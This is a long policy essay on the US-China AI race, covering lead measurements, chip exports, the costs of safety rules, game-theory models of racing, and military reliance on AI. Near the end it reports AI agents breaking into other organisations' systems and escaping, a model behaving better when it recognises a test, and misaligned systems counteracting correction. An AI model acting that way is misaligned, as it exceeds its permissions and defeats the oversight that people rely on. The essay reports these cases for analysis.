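Every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, so the United States has held first place for over three years. But on the same index, it has never kept a level of capability to itself for more than 14 months. This record supports a plan that requires only first place, but not one that requires a lasting monopoly on some dangerous capability.

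### What shortens a lead and what lengthens it

Followers learn from what leaders publish, and from the news that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the method secret. DeepSeek matched it in a little over four months with R1, then published the weights and an account of how it had trained the model, which American engineers could also read. Researchers also carry knowledge when they change jobs, although fewer of them return to China than people often suppose. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI, cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and reports that 87 of them were still at such institutions in 2025.

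A quicker way to catch up is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this with millions of exchanges, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar accusation against Chinese developers. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

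Distillation can copy only what appears in a model's answers to users. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 lags far behind in hacking. This is plausible because the American companies' safeguards block many hacking requests, so a copier has fewer answers to train on. If this is right, those safeguards have been protecting part of the lead.

Theft of a model's weights would be far more serious than distillation, because the thief would have the model itself and the developer's lead in that model would end immediately. A company that distils a model still has to train its own, which is usually weaker. The public accusations of September 2026 were about distillation, so they are not evidence that China has stolen weights.

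Chips, however, help the United States keep its lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written for Astral Codex Ten in late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the United States had about ten times China's total computing power, which he thought was worth a lead of one to two years. China's measured lag is much shorter, so either he overestimated what computing power is worth, or copying and smuggling cancel much of the advantage. Qian also considers advanced chips and memory the limit on Chinese developers. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this is of little use to laboratories without chips.

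American companies also have more money. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to AI Index figures that crypto.news (2026) reported. These figures overstate the difference because much of China's investment comes from the state.

The last mechanism, which Aschenbrenner expected, is AI that speeds up AI research. But a follower four months behind will soon have a similar assistant, and if the model is open, so will everyone else. The lag in months has not yet widened steadily. Even if it stays constant, being behind could matter more, because the leader gets further ahead in four months when progress is faster.

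### Selling chips to China

Two meanings of dominance conflict on chip exports. Nvidia should sell its chips to China if dominance means that the world runs on American technology, but not if it means being well ahead of China in capability, because computing power is America's largest advantage.

Alexander uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. With no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would be about ten. If the government allowed sales of an advanced chip that was then under discussion, the ratio could fall to about two. Alexander expects safety rules to raise the cost of training by 1 or 2%, and a 2% increase would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8. A safety rule would have to make training five times as expensive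 to reduce the advantage as much as the chip sales could.

Supporters of chip exports say that selling to China discourages it from making its own chips, and that scarcity teaches Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Alexander replies that China wants to be self-sufficient anyway, so it would use American chips while developing its own. He also denies that Chinese models are more efficient. His first reply is persuasive, but some evidence contradicts the second. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, attributes part of China's recent progress to researchers who have learned to optimise models for domestic hardware, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips. Even so, Huawei's next chip is expected to do 2 quadrillion operations a second at low precision, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's latest.

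Supporters also argue that a very large American lead might alarm Beijing into starting a crash programme. Alexander points out that anyone who believes this should worry less about safety rules, because they too would keep the lead modest.

The administration has acted on both meanings of dominance. In December 2025, after Alexander wrote, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is older than the chip in the think tank's projection, so the estimated twofold ratio doesn't apply directly. The Commerce Department later tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly postponed some releases as a result. If so, the controls slow Chinese developers, at least when officials close the loopholes.

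Alexander accuses David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, of inconsistency for citing the race with China to oppose safety regulation while trying to loosen export controls. The charge is fair if Sacks wants the US to lead in capability. If he mainly wants American companies to supply the world, his two positions are consistent, but then he can't defend both by pointing to the danger of a more capable China.

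### Testing, security and transparency

A safety rule can require a company to test its models, secure them, disclose information or wait. These requirements take such different amounts of money and time that a single estimate for safety in general makes little sense.

Testing is the easiest to price. Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test frontier models for dangerous abilities, have yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million. From there, he allowed $25 million for a company doing similar work at higher salaries. He also guessed that GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the real cost lay in complexity, staff and delay, and suggested an overall figure of 1%, or $250 million to $750 million on his numbers.

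An earlier estimate was similarly low. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024), written for an advocacy group that wanted compulsory testing, put the cost of tests at $235,000, or 0.12% of the $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini. Running the tests is cheap. In AISI's simulated network attack, one full attempt by an Anthropic model cost about $85 in fees. The expensive part is paying specialists to build the network and interpret the results.

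Alexander's estimate has several weak points. The percentage depends heavily on the size of the training run, and $25 million of testing is 2.5% of a $1 billion run. His tenfold correction rests on informal conversations. More importantly, the estimate converts staff time and delay into money, but a company with plenty of money can still have too few people who understand its newest model. If those people spend a month answering a regulator's questions, a larger budget can't make up for the lost time.

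A late release also costs revenue. If a new model would earn $1 billion a month, postponing it by 30 days costs forty times the $25 million testing budget. None of these figures includes repairs. A test that finds nothing costs little, but one that finds the fault in the earlier example leads to two months of repairs. Those repairs are due to the fault as much as to the rule, but a company could avoid them by not testing.

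Alexander is still right about testing itself, because even 2.5% would not change who leads. Anyone arguing that safety rules slow AI development would have to point to rules other than testing requirements.

He gives no figure for security. Restricting access to model weights slows the engineers who use them, and vetting staff slows hiring. But security also protects the lead. Suppose strict security shortens a company's four-month lead by one week, or about 6%, and theft would eliminate the lead. The security is then worthwhile if it removes a risk of theft of more than about 6%, without counting any benefit to safety. California's SB 53, which safety advocates supported, requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights.

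Transparency takes little staff time. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the biggest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and report serious dangers to the government. The larger risk is that disclosure helps competitors. A model's written-out reasoning is as valuable to anyone distilling the model as it is to outside researchers checking its behaviour, so companies have begun to hide it. A government can avoid much of this problem by receiving sensitive information in confidence, but the public then has to trust the government's judgement.

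Some rules are more burdensome than these. Alexander objects to Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to do yearly assessments and offer appeals. That burden falls on users of AI, including small ones, and he thinks China's best chance of winning is in applying AI. The law has little to do with safety in the sense used here, but companies that complain about "AI regulation" often mean rules like it.

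### Delay

If the government took 30 days to review each new frontier model, and the company stopped all development during the review, that pause would use up a quarter of a four-month lead, an eighth of an eight-month lead, or half of the two-month lead implied by DeepSeek's own tests.

The loss can also be measured by a model's task horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. If horizons double every four months, a company that loses 30 days of development will have a model whose horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(30/120), or about 1.19. For example, the horizon would be ten hours instead of nearly twelve.

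A review sets a company back much less if it can keep training its next model in the meantime. The public gets each model 30 days late, but the company's research is barely delayed. The tenth model is no later than the first, whereas halts in development add up. Three 30-day halts a year would use up a four-month lead in sixteen months if the rival kept its pace. An official designing a review should therefore care more about what the company may do while it waits than about whether the review takes 20 days or 40.

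Real reviews would fall between these cases. The company loses income and user feedback during the review, and its best engineers are busy with the reviewers. If it may not use the new model for its own research during that time, the loss of lead time rises back towards a quarter. A halt in training, such as the one OpenAI imposed on itself in the summer of 2026, sets a company back more than a review that lets training continue.

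Delaying a release helps the leader in some ways. Rivals can't distil a model they can't access, so they have to wait too. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The 30-day review would give hospitals and software companies a longer head start if they could use the model during it to find their own weaknesses, but not if only officials had access.

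How much delay to accept is a matter of judgement. Amodei's condition is that a slowdown must not let China catch up. With a four-month lead, that would allow even a complete 30-day halt, though not one at every release. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. The measurements support that worry, because without a threshold, people can treat any measured lead as too small.

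### Reliability and adoption

Some advocates argue that safety work can pay for itself, because people will use AI sooner if they trust it. Wilson compared AI with aviation and food, where customers buy partly because someone has tested the product. She reported that only 5% of American businesses were using AI, that 39% of Americans would trust it at work, and that 96% considered principles of trustworthy AI important for trust.

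Surveys like these don't show that a tested model sells better than an untested one, because they only record what people say they want. Business use of AI has grown well beyond 5% since 2024 without any federal testing requirement, so the lack of one can't have been the main obstacle to adoption. It may still be an obstacle in hospitals or power stations, where a mistake can do serious harm.

*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, a 2025 essay from the company AE Studio, makes a stronger version of the argument. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed it as an alignment technique, and every leading company adopted it because it made chatbots much more useful, so in this case safety work brought developers a net benefit.

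The ten recent papers the essay also lists are less convincing. Several describe ways to make models better at mathematics or planning, which their inventors would have wanted anyway. Another tries to reduce the loss of abilities during alignment training, which confirms that the loss occurs. A reader commented that if governments subsidised alignment, companies could relabel ordinary product work as alignment to collect the money.

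Customers' purchases give the argument limited support. Stanford HAI expects companies to compete more on cost and reliability as their models become equally capable. But the Business Times reported that cheap Chinese models have been gaining users, and Axios thought buyers would often prefer a model close to the frontier that was 40% cheaper and open to modification. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested and never refused to help develop working attacks on software, but these problems don't seem to have deterred many buyers.

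One would expect this if customers pay to avoid their own losses. A business will pay extra for an assistant that doesn't delete its files. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, since the harm would fall mostly on other people. The market therefore rewards some alignment work, but leaves the prevention of misuse to developers willing to bear the cost or to governments that require it.

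## What models of an AI race imply

The fifth premise of the argument for dominance compares the security a country loses by slowing down with the security it loses by accepting more dangerous systems. The risk each side accepts depends on what it expects the other to do, so measuring the lead can't settle the comparison. Researchers therefore use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. They usually look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

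The probabilities of disaster in these models follow from numbers the modellers chose, so they are not forecasts. The models are more useful for working out what a person has to believe to think that racing is the safer course.

### A leader and a follower

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford report that *AI & Society* published in 2016. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

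A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins. At e = 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap D. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − D. It would then finish first and could expect a payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what that outcome is worth to the follower. Overtaking therefore gains the follower nothing as long as

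s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or more simply s ≤ D/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level, s, that won't tempt the follower to overtake. If D/e is at most 1, that level is s = D/e, and the probability of disaster is 1 − D/e. If D/e is greater than 1, the leader chooses s = 1, and the probability of disaster is zero. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with D as the gap between the top two.

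With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster is 80%. Either lowering enmity to 0.4 or widening the gap to 0.5 reduces it to 50%. With both changes, the leader can take every precaution.

Supporters of dominance can point out that a longer lead makes the leader safer in this model, and critics can point out that less hostility does too. Only the ratio of lead to hostility matters, so neither side can claim that its remedy is the fundamental one. The worst case is a close, hostile race, which is roughly how American officials describe the competition with China.

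A policy of dominance could increase both the gap and the enmity. Suppose faster construction and export controls widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.3, but the accompanying rhetoric raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 62.5%. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. If the United States is ahead, the relevant enmity is how much Beijing would mind an American victory, and a promise of "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance probably increases it.

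The gap, D, is the leader's lead divided by the time a team would save by dropping every precaution. If the United States is four months ahead and full precautions would take 20 months, D is 0.2. If they would take two months, as in the earlier example of the faulty model, D is 2, and the leader can make the repair without any danger of losing its place. Halving the time that precautions take has the same effect on D as doubling the lead. Supporters of dominance therefore have their own reason to fund research that makes precautions faster. Armstrong and colleagues similarly propose favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners gains little speed.

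Much depends on how bad a disaster is compared with defeat. At an enmity of 1, the follower regards the two as equally bad, so it will take any risk to avoid defeat. Few people who have thought about human extinction would consider it no worse than losing to a rival. Someone who thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as a rival's success, with both measured against their own side's success, has an enmity of 0.1. If the follower had that enmity, a gap of only 0.1 would let the leader take every precaution.

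Enmity could also be higher than 1, among people who would prefer a disaster to the rival winning, but Armstrong and colleagues left this case out. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warned that reasoning like the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

### Whether it helps to know who is ahead

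Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. They assumed that chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if each team knows every team's capability.

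For a team that knows nothing, each cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning and adds danger in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A leader who knows that a rival is just behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. But full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners makes a big difference. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 50% with no knowledge, 78% with partial knowledge and 67% with full knowledge.

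This finding isn't a reason for CAISI and Epoch AI to stop measuring the gap between American and Chinese models. Companies that test their own models every week already know something about their capabilities, and a leader that then learns it is far ahead can take more precautions. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for safety work requires knowing that. But the finding does count against publishing a narrow gap as a call to race harder.

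More competitors also usually increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. They found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are competing.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

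Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large danger would not restrain both sides in a race to AGI, though many people expect it to, just as the fear of nuclear war did. His model has two players, each able to deploy AGI at a cost. If the system is aligned, the first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize. If it is misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it.

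Suppose the prize is worth 25, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each side. The side that deploys first has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −10. The other side gets none of the prize but shares the danger, so its expected payoff is −20. Both sides would prefer that neither deploy, which would give each of them 0, but a side that thinks the other is about to deploy does better by deploying first.

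If the catastrophe instead caused a loss of 1,000, the leader's payoff would fall to −190 and the follower's to −200, so going first would still be better by 10. The loss is in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. In this example, a player will deploy to forestall its rival whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5. With the original, smaller loss, deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Raising the loss to 1,000 extends the region to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe creates more situations in which both sides race towards an expected loss.

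The result depends on what happens when a player waits. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy an equally dangerous system now. But he also assumes that time spent on safety research makes alignment more likely, so waiting could lower the risk if the rival isn't ready to deploy. Suppose a delay would raise the chance of alignment from 80% to 90%, even if the rival then took the whole prize. In the first example, waiting would have an expected payoff of −10, the same as deploying at once. If the payoff from a catastrophe were −1,000, the expected payoff would be −100 for waiting and −190 for deploying. The size of the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison, and a bigger one is a stronger reason to wait.

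Tan explains the contrast with nuclear weapons in much the same way. A government that refrains from a first strike can expect the peace to continue, so the destruction a war would bring does deter it. Whether AI is similar depends on how soon the rival could act. If China is four to eight months behind, it cannot deploy an equivalent system on the day an American company decides whether to release its own. Tan accepts that a leader who can verify that its rival is far from ready can weigh the risks normally again. He adds that verification could have the opposite effect near the end of the race, when a follower who learns that the leader is about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

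Tan also considers players who think their own system is safer than their rival's. If one side thinks its system has an 80% chance of being aligned and the rival's only 70%, it expects a payoff of −30 from letting the rival go first in the original example, and the advantage of deploying doubles from 10 to 20. This "saviour premium" grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who fear AI most have the strongest reason to hurry. He cites Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as examples. American officials who want democracies to develop advanced AI first reason similarly. One side may be right that its system is safer, but if both believe this, at least one is wrong and both speed up.

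The result also depends on the assumption that second place is worth almost nothing. If the loser were guaranteed 40% of the prize in the original example, neither side would deploy until doing so was worthwhile for the two of them together. The loser's share in the real world may already be substantial, because many of AI's benefits go to whoever adopts it widely. Tan's model fits a race for a decisive weapon better than a race for economic growth.

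Tan contrasts his results with those of a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can stably choose safe development if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain. The RAND model covers what players would choose before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes the rival will accelerate. An American official who is certain that China will go on regardless is making the same assumption as Tan, and it is the first premise of the argument for dominance.

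### When a country would gain by pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does not assume what the rival will do. In its model, two countries compete to develop superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. If the winner raced, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, but if the winner paused, there is no such risk. A safe outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, while a catastrophe is worth −C to both. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.

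When W = 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and C is how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat, as a multiple of the gap between defeat and victory. Armstrong and colleagues in effect set C to 0, making a catastrophe no worse than defeat, which is why racing looked so tempting in a hostile contest.

Suppose two equally capable countries face the lower of Roussel and colleagues' two levels of technological uncertainty, with W = 1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A country that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning to about 82%, but victory now carries the 15% risk. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which drops below 0.5 once C passes about 1.6. Above that value, neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause. Pausing while the rival races is the better choice only if C is above about 8.9.

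If both countries think going from defeat to catastrophe would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as going from victory to defeat, each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. Roussel and colleagues call this "Trust". An official who thinks it would be twice as bad should want a mutual pause but fear pausing alone. Treaties and inspections would be valuable to such an official because they could change what each country expects the other to do.

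A smaller prize makes a mutual pause easier. With the prize, W, at 0.7, C only needs to be about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty helps nearly as much, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

A longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but makes it harder to persuade the follower to pause too. If one country is ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale, it wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice. The leader will pause even if the follower races once C is above about 1.4. But the follower will keep racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6, more than twice the value at which it would pause if the two were level. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses alone, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to just under 6% but raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

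These numbers assume that a country that pauses can still win and that any superintelligence it builds is certain to be safe, so pausing here resembles slow, careful development more than a moratorium. If careful development also carried some risk, the benefit of pausing would be smaller. The 15% figure is uncertain too. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale, but those surveys don't isolate how much of that risk racing adds. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost in speed, C would have to reach 2.9 for a mutual pause to be stable.

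Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, which would raise the value of C that governments perceive. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration signed by 28 countries at Britain's AI summit that November, and Biden's executive order. But Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and much of their other evidence predates the revocation. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter and later called for a ban on superintelligence. This is a reason to check their assumptions, though readers can verify the algebra themselves.

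### Competition among American companies

Even if a government cannot control China, it can control its own companies, and Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the race among them in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model follows three companies through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI models more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any one company ruins all three.

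| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to 0.06% and its rivals respond | 35% at each rival | – | 57% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Companies choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
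| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan asks how much danger another month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. For an industry acting together, the answer is r, the monthly rate at which it discounts later income. For a company racing against N − 1 others, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is Nr because a company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second is there because a head start takes customers from rivals, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from it. With Gan's numbers, r is 0.25% a month and the company's threshold is about 8.3%, or 33 times as high.

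Gan chose κ to make companies spend half their computing power on capability, so the model is not evidence that they will race this hard. If a head start mattered half as much, they would spend 8% and the risk would be 49%. The 75% risk and the 18 months are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. The common rule is much safer than racing in both versions, but the gap in risk shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

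The share of that gap due to the commercial contest also depends on the order of the calculation. In the 75% version, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after making companies count all the danger they create closes only 39%. The contest and companies' failure to count all the danger reinforce each other, so no single percentage describes the effect of competition.

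Gan applied the model to the White House Accord and concluded that it would not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed and doesn't change the reward for speed. The Accord could still reduce the risk by increasing safety work. In the model, if every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would respond by racing faster. That reduction is slightly larger than one company could achieve by almost stopping its capability research. But the Accord doesn't require companies to increase that share, and the model cannot be used to estimate how well the Accord's audits would work.

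He also found that companies would slow down if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could then get ahead. Publishing them would fit poorly with a policy of dominance, since Chinese developers could read them too.

The model is hard to use as a guide to policy mainly because it leaves out China. A rule that stretched takeoff from 18 months to 69 would make it last far longer than the American lead. A rule that halved the computing power spent on capability would delay the end of takeoff by about four months and, in Gan's model, reduce the risk from 75% to 66%. Four months is the lower end of the estimated lead over China. A government that accepted Gan's figures would have to decide whether cutting the risk of catastrophe by nine points was worth letting China draw level. Most defence ministries would spend a great deal to reduce a comparable threat by that much.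 Someone who thought the initial risk was 1% would see far less reason to adopt the rule.

### War and the other dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race to superintelligence: a rival might overtake the United States, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of the technology. The models cover loss of control and the possibility that the leader loses, but not war. In all of them, a follower can only go faster, take more risks or stop, whereas a real government can also sabotage or attack its rival.

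A long lead may be less safe than the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests. In that model, a follower who is far behind gives up trying to overtake, and the leader can be careful. But a nuclear-armed state that expected to become permanently inferior might try to stop the leader by force while it still could. Rendall and colleagues observe that states that feared a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war in the past. The United States and China could fight over AI in Taiwan, which China claims and which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

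They are cautious about how likely this is. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. The fear would be greater if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves. They point out that in the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war rather than let its adversary gain an advantage.

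A race could also make an accidental war more likely. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no reliable way to measure AI capability, so two sides could each believe they would win. Faster military systems leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state falling behind might be tempted to automate its decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of such decisions, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep the promise under pressure.

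Racing also leaves less time for alignment research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. In Tan's terms, joint work raises the chance of alignment for whichever side deploys. This would help the United States even if China finished first, since everyone benefits if the winner knows how to align its system.

Rendall and colleagues argue that Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety depends on several other conditions. China must not attack before the United States reaches superintelligence. The United States must then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules, and it must care enough about those rules to use its advantage to secure them. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator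 in the United States. None of the models includes this danger, because each treats a country or company as a single player with fixed aims.

### What companies did in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), under the revised policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

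This is close to how the leader behaves in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a wider gap allows more precautions. The rule is reasonable for one company, since a pause that lets a less careful rival take the lead may make nobody safer. But if every company adopted it, a company could pause only when it was well ahead, and none would pause in a close race, when the risk in the model is highest. Qian found the same difficulty in Washington, where no one could say how large a lead would be enough.

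The companies acted more cautiously that summer than the policy suggested. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents had broken into another company's systems. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached outside organisations during tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Neither company made its pause conditional on rivals stopping too.

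These pauses disprove the claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to slow down alone. They are weaker evidence against Tan, whose theory concerns a catastrophe that everyone shares equally. When an agent escapes, the company that built it faces investigations, possible lawsuits and embarrassment, while its competitors avoid most of the harm. This unequal harm doesn't cancel out in Tan's equations, and he proposes private liability as a way to slow a race. He also predicted that a limited disaster would do little to slow the race unless it changed the players' incentives. The incidents may have changed the incentives of the companies directly involved.

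The pauses were also a fairly small setback. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lead, even if all development stops, and these companies stopped only part of theirs. Anthropic released a new model on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing one two days later. The benefits may have made up for some of the lost time, since customers don't want an agent that ignores its limits. Pausing for several months over a fault that had not yet harmed anyone would set a company back far more, and Anthropic's February policy would not require it to do so unless it was well ahead.

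## Alignment as a condition of usable military and intelligence systems

In the models of an AI race, misalignment is a possible catastrophe, but it can also make a system less useful to the military. An army that can't rely on a system will either leave it unused or keep it away from important work, and then being first to build it brings little military advantage. If so, a policy of dominance that neglects alignment would give up part of that advantage, even if no catastrophe happens.

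CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers and two colleagues, makes this argument in detail. Until recently, they write, AI models were not capable enough to analyse a mass of intelligence reports reliably, plan a whole operation or run a cyberattack alone. Agencies therefore gave them little authority. Analysis systems saw only some of the data, planning systems could not carry out their plans, and hacking systems ran in closed environments under human supervision. As models improve, agencies lose more by keeping these limits, because a better analysis system can do more with wider access and a better planning system can do more with a connection to the command system. CNAS expects that commanders' only reason to keep the limits will eventually be doubt about what the system would do without them.

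Soldiers have always used equipment that fails, so the claim that armed forces gain only from systems they can rely on is too strong if taken literally. A commander can plan around a missile that misses one time in five, but needs a fair idea of how often a system will fail and in what way. The argument therefore depends on whether misalignment is harder to plan around than ordinary unreliability.

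### How misalignment differs from unreliability

CNAS gives three reasons to think it is. The first is that improving a misaligned system may increase the harm it does, whereas improving an unreliable one usually reduces it. If a targeting system has learned to target the wrong things, making it more capable may only help it find more of them.

Misalignment can also stay hidden during development, because the wrong objective may produce the right behaviour under test conditions. Suppose enemy vehicles nearly always stood beside radio masts in the targeting system's training pictures, and the system learned to look for masts. It would pass tests that used similar pictures, then pick out ambulances in a city where ambulances park beside masts. Researchers have produced this kind of failure in a simple video game. They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of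 the course. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

The third difference is that a misaligned system's errors tend to add up. If a hundred supply decisions are each wrong by a tonne in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the net error is typically about ten tonnes. If they are all wrong in the same direction, it is a hundred tonnes. CNAS adds that a misaligned system may counteract attempts to correct it.

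CNAS illustrates ordinary unreliability with two failures of the Patriot air-defence missile. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A small rounding error in the battery's timing software had grown while the system was switched on, and after about 100 hours the clock was off by a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for the Scud in the wrong place. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied servicemen.

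The 1991 case resembles misalignment in one way. The Patriot's designers had expected crews to move and restart the battery often, so the fault appeared only when soldiers used it in a way the designers had not planned for. But engineers could trace the fault to a particular calculation, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. They can't trace faults this way in a neural network, which may have trillions of learned parameters and no line of code that specifies its objective. Unlike the Patriot's clock, a neural network may also perform better when it is being inspected.

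The Patriot's later history also counts against a simple version of the argument. Armies kept buying it after these failures, and it is now among the most sought-after air-defence systems. Its owners could keep using a weapon that had killed allied airmen partly because engineers could explain what had gone wrong. It is hard to give commanders a comparable explanation when an AI system fails.

### What testing can miss

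Tests are less informative when a model behaves better because it has detected the test. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 indicated less than 10% of the time that it might be under test, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so more than 80% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the newer model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often, so its good results were partly due to recognising the tests.

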